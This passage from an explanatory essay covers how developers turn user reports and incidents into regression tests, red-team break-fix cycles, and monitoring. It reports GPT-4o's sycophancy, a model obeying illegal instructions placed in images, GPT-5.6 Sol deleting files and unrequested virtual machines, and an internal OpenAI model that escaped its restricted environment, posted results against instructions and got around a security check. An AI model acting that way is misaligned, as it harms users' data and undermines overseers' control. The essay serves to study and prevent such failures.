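2. Write variants that change the wording, the food, and how early in the conversation the customer mentions it. One might say "peanuts put my brother in hospital", another might concern prawns.
3. Give the app team half of the variants and hold back the rest until it has finished the repair. Someone outside the team should write them.
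4. Add harmless requests that a clumsy repair might spoil, such as a customer with no allergies who wants a satay sauce.

Here are some invented results for the three proposals.

| Test | Word list | No nuts in any recipe | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation: unsafe recipes in 20 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants the team saw: unsafe recipes in 100 runs | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Variants held back: unsafe recipes in 100 runs | 60 | 40 | 2 |
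| Harmless requests: spoiled answers in 100 runs | 0 | 55 | 1 |

All three repairs pass on the customer's wording. The word list also passes on the variants the app team saw, because the team added words until it did. But three of the five held-back variants use none of those words, so the app still drops the message and the assistant still suggests the dangerous food. Leaving out nuts doesn't protect people allergic to prawns, and it ruins the satay sauce for everyone else.

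Sending the whole conversation is clearly the best of the three. The few remaining failures have a different cause. The model now receives the message but sometimes ignores it. The supermarket should report these failures to the model's supplier and consider adding a filter that checks each recipe against the allergies the customer has mentioned.

Once the app team has seen the results, it knows the held-back variants, so the next repair has to be tested on new ones. The supermarket also has to rerun the test whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the app stays the same.

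OpenAI builds one of its tests from users' reports in a similar way. It takes ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and has a new model answer again. It then counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. A new model would probably repeat fewer of its predecessors' errors anyway, because different models make different mistakes, though OpenAI may also have dealt with the reported errors better than with the tendency behind them. The count of all errors is therefore the better measure of progress.

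Measuring performance on harmless requests matters most when a model could pass by doing nothing, as a coding agent could avoid overwriting files by refusing to touch any. OpenAI therefore also scores whether the agent finishes a difficult task without overwriting a user's work. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but matched it on the combined score. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

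### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

A stored test covers only failures that someone has already thought of, so people also need to attack the repaired system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the "break-fix cycles" that Microsoft used for its Phi-3 language models. Testers attack a system, developers repair it, and they repeat the process until the system withstands a wide range of attacks.

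One round of fixing and testing is rarely enough, because a fix can introduce new risks or leave other attacks working. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the same kind of instructions in an image. A regression test made only of typed requests would have missed this failure.

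Repairs can also extend further than expected. Microsoft safety-trained the Phi-3.5 models only in English, but the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Developers therefore have to test how far a repair extends, since it could be narrower or wider than they intended.

Some flaws need more than one repair. In a video-processing product, an outdated component let attackers use a malicious file to reach Microsoft's internal systems. The product team updated the component and also isolated it from the network. If the updated component has a similar flaw, the isolation should still prevent an attacker from reaching anything through it.

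Microsoft's red team finds problems but leaves fixing them to the product teams, which have the staff and money to do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work to finish, because a long enough prompt can in theory draw out any answer a model has some chance of giving. They aim instead to make attacks cost more than they are worth. That is sensible against attackers, but it doesn't help ordinary users such as the customer with the allergic guest. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't report how many rounds Phi-3 needed or how much each one helped.

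### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

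OpenAI acted quickly on the complaints, but it had missed its chance to prevent them. The expert testers' unease was not formal grounds for stopping the launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered risks from malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as invented facts and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress.

The favourable results were also not fully independent of the model's training. In the small trial with users, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also added to the training, so the model could be expected to do well on them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

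The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic only when combined, in which case testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

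### Claude's quality faults

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when users complained that its Claude models had got worse. It found three separate faults each time. The first three affected the service that runs the models, and the other three mainly affected Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Fault | Began | Ended | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September | Worse answers |
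| An error in server settings | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code |
| A change to how Claude picks each word set off a hidden software fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Inconsistent answers |
| Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
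| An instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company couldn't at first tell the reports from normal variation in feedback. The first fault affected only 0.8% of requests to one model until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A customer whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

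Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't sent as feedback, so a report was valuable for the conversation that came with it. Anthropic could see that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem that sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. It removed the workaround the following August because it believed it had fixed the cause. This exposed the third fault, a deeper one that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September. It might have thought the repair was complete if it had not then noticed reports from users of another model that fitted the same fault. It reversed the change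 for that model on 12 September.

The trouble in 2026 also began with a fix. Users had complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort setting. Users then complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the original default after about five weeks.

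Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why staff needed over a week to find the cause of the next fault. The fault occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated reviewers had missed it, and two unrelated experiments interfered with attempts to reproduce it.

Anthropic had already dealt with the first two faults when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. Two days later, it introduced the last fault, a new instruction that had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when staff removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests.

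In 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of the live service. In spring 2026, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems users reported. The new tests weren't enough, though they may still have been useful, since these faults were different from the 2025 ones. That year Anthropic also promised more specific measures. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, it will test each change to Claude Code's instructions on every model, and it will gradually introduce any change that might make Claude less intelligent.

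### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

In the third case, the developer had published a warning before the complaints. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI simulated how the Sol model would behave in its staff's coding work. It found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

During internal use, a staff member authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. OpenAI described the incident in the system card, stressed that such behaviour was still rare, and advised people to supervise the model during long coding tasks. A preview edition of the card already contained a general warning that the model might go beyond what users intended.

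Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, soon reported lost files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an investor who lost almost everything on his Mac. It also describes a developer who said Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home folder, though he had backups.

Willison (2026) quotes a 16 July statement in which Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had investigated a handful of reports. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off its protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder. That explanation doesn't obviously cover the virtual machines, where Sol chose substitutes for things it couldn't find, so a repair for one problem might not prevent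 the other.

Techzine reports that OpenAI changed Codex's instructions, steered users towards safer permission settings and added safeguards. 0dev's short summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, also mentions stricter automatic checks on risky deletions and further training. The training probably took longer to reach users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Codex kept the July versions when ChatGPT got new models on 6 August.

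OpenAI has not explained why it didn't add these protections before the launch. Its view that the behaviour was rare probably contributed. OpenAI had also cautioned that its simulation was a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it. A check before each large deletion would protect the many users who never see a warning in a system card.

There may have been earlier warnings too. A user's forum post from March 2026, copied on longform.social, lists complaints dating back to September 2025 about Codex deleting files. The list is unverified, comes from someone who says they lost their own files, and concerns earlier models. If it is accurate, OpenAI had ten months to turn such complaints into regression tests.

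### Tests built from incidents inside OpenAI

OpenAI did build tests from the failures of another model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff used the model under monitoring before any public release, and it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, it got out of its restricted environment and posted results publicly, although its user had told it to post them only inside the company. In another, it got around a security check that had blocked it.

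OpenAI stopped staff from using the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the work, because each step can look acceptable while the series does not.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

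The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI gives no numbers and acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same action in a recreated situation, so an uneventful run may mean only that the safeguards had nothing to catch. It also doesn't say whether it set aside any incidents for testing when it designed the safeguards. If it set none aside, the replay resembles the supermarket's test of the customer's original wording and reveals little about new kinds of failure.

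The severity ratings are also worth rechecking. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A developer should rate such a near miss by what it could have done, especially if it will become a regression test.

Like the supermarket, OpenAI had a problem with wrongful refusals. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Users can let the model continue if the monitor has paused it by mistake. As with any approval screen, OpenAI needs to check that users read the warning before they do this.

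### When an organisation resists the findings

Some findings never lead to a repair because they are unwelcome inside the organisation. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who work on red teaming or closely related tasks. Eleven described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch.

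One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another helped test an AI weather system. His team paused the sensors that supplied its data, which exposed a flaw in the basic design that the defenders couldn't fix. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop.

Red teams can also lack the standing to insist on changes. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers. In another organisation, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would notice only the worst.

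These are the testers' own accounts, and Ren and colleagues didn't interview their bosses. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers. The study can't show how common such pressure is in China or anywhere else. Its recommendation to involve red teams throughout development still makes sense, because a flaw in the basic design is much easier to fix before anyone has built on it.

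Someone also needs the authority to delay a release. It shouldn't be the person whose bonus depends on the launch date, or anyone who reports to them. At the supermarket, it could be the head of food safety. She should see the original reports as well as a summary. If several testers feel uneasy, she should be able to delay a launch for a week without having to prove that something is wrong. If the chief executive overrules her, he should have to write down why.

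A short delay can be worthwhile even when the testers' concern is probably mistaken. Suppose a week's delay costs £20,000, a serious flaw that reaches customers costs £400,000, and a week of extra testing would find the flaw half the time. The delay saves money on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the testers are right.

Authority helps only if the organisation has also decided when to use it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over faults in a model's behaviour. A year later it measured such a fault in GPT-5.6 and judged it rare enough to release the model with a warning. The supermarket should therefore set its limits before the test results arrive. For example, it could refuse to release any version that is worse than the previous one at avoiding irreversible harm, unless it has added a new safeguard.

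### Telling people what happened to their reports

The supermarket should tell the customer who reported the peanut butter what it did about her report. It might write, "You told us on 14 June that our assistant forgot a guest's allergy. The app was dropping earlier messages. We have corrected this in version 2.5, so please update. If it happens again, reply to this message."

This message gets her to install the repair and to watch for the failure, which she already knows how to recognize. After Anthropic repaired one affected model, later user reports helped it find a second in September 2025. The supermarket should also write to people whose reports it rejected, because some of them will be able to explain what its staff misunderstood.

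Anthropic tells users about outcomes publicly. During the 2025 faults, it posted updates on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), then linked to the full explanation. In 2026, it said that people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples had helped it find and fix the faults, and it reset usage limits for all subscribers.

Hearing back probably encourages people to report again, since some doubt that anyone reads their feedback. But there appears to be no direct evidence that telling people the outcome brings in more reports of AI failures. Anthropic hasn't published figures on whether thanking people led to more reports.

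A developer could test whether telling people the outcome of their reports makes them more likely to report again. It would send the outcome to a random half of the people who report something, then count how many in each half report again within three months. If 5% normally do, it would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 7.5%. It should also check whether the extra reports are usable, since a friendly reply might mainly encourage people to send more of what they sent before.
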